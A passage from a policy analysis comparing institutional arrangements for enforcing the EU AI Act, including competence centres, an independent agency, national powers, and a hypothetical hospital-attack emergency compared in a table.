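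Novelli and colleagues suggest that each country could set up a "competence centre" inside an existing regulator and bring in lawyers, computer scientists and other specialists for particular cases. These centres could be the members of such a network. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin or the network regulator BNetzA could host one. A centre would be quicker to create than a new agency and could draw on its host's knowledge of an industry, though it would face the same trouble recruiting technical staff.

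A network can easily end up sharing information without any member having to act. Zenner and Koomen criticize coordination bodies in general for this, although they propose one themselves as a first step. The best way to prevent it is to give the members tasks with deadlines and pay them for the work, as the medicines system does. The institutes would still need the AI Office to obtain access and give orders, so a network could supplement the central office but not replace it.

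### Stronger national powers

Supporters of national powers can argue that they provide a backup. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the AI Act's resilience as adequate because other authorities may compensate if one fails. But a backup authority is of little use without staff, and the paper also reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both types of authority the Act requires.

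*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Office also needs national authorities' help with coercive measures on national territory, such as entering a company's office without the company's consent. An independent EU agency would need the same help.

More national power would also make contradictory decisions more likely. Unlike the EDPB, the AI Board can't issue binding rulings when authorities disagree. Novelli and colleagues consider this a weakness, particularly in countries where democracy is in decline and police might use facial recognition against legitimate protests. They argue that the freedom countries have to protect their citizens also allows some to ignore the rules. A binding vote could resolve disputes about AI systems, as it does in data protection, but the Meta case suggests legislators would have to set very short deadlines.

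### The same emergency under each arrangement

Suppose hospitals in Poland and Spain discover on the same morning that AI agents are breaking into their computers, and the traces lead to one American developer's model.

| Arrangement | Access to the model | Evidence from all countries | Correction by a second authority | Action within days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office in the Commission | Yes, by law | Mostly, through reports to the Commission | Courts only | Possible, but untried |
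| Independent agency | Yes, if legislators transfer the powers | Yes, if reports go to the agency | Board of Appeal, then courts | Possible with an emergency procedure |
| Network of national institutes | Through the AI Office or by agreement | Yes, if members share it | A second institute can dispute the findings | Tests and warnings, but no orders |
| Stronger national powers | Hard for a small country | Only with a shared database | Yes, but countries may contradict each other | Yes, within the country |

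Poland could act first under the national arrangement, but its order might achieve little. A country can stop a dangerous medicine by keeping it out of its pharmacies, whereas the agents in this example could attack Polish hospitals from servers in the United States even if Poland had banned the model. Only the developer could shut them down quickly, so the authorities would need someone who could get the developer to respond on Monday morning. The Commission is better placed to do that than any single country because it can threaten the developer's access to the whole EU market.

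If the attackers had downloaded an open model and were running it on their own computers, the developer couldn't stop them either. The authorities could at least easily get the model for testing, because anyone can download it. CEPS proposes legal duties for the platforms that distribute these files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This could slow the spread of a dangerous model, but it couldn't recall existing copies, and determined criminals could get the model elsewhere.

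A Board of Appeal or a court mostly helps companies that think a decision was too harsh, but hospitals need protection from a supervisor that does nothing. Zenner and Koomen partly address this by proposing deadlines for each stage of a case, including its opening. If the agency missed one, it would have to notify an independent oversight board, and the Board of Appeal could eventually set a binding completion date. But they take their deadlines from the new data protection rules, which allow 12 to 15 months. The ECB's 48-hour emergency limit would be a better model for the hospitals' situation.

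The AI Office could adopt the banking system's joint teams without waiting for an agency. The Commission already employs national officials on secondment, so it could staff a team for each large developer with officials from several countries. They would have to follow the Commission's instructions. But when the hospitals called, the Polish and Spanish authorities could have colleagues in Brussels who already knew the model and the people who had built it.
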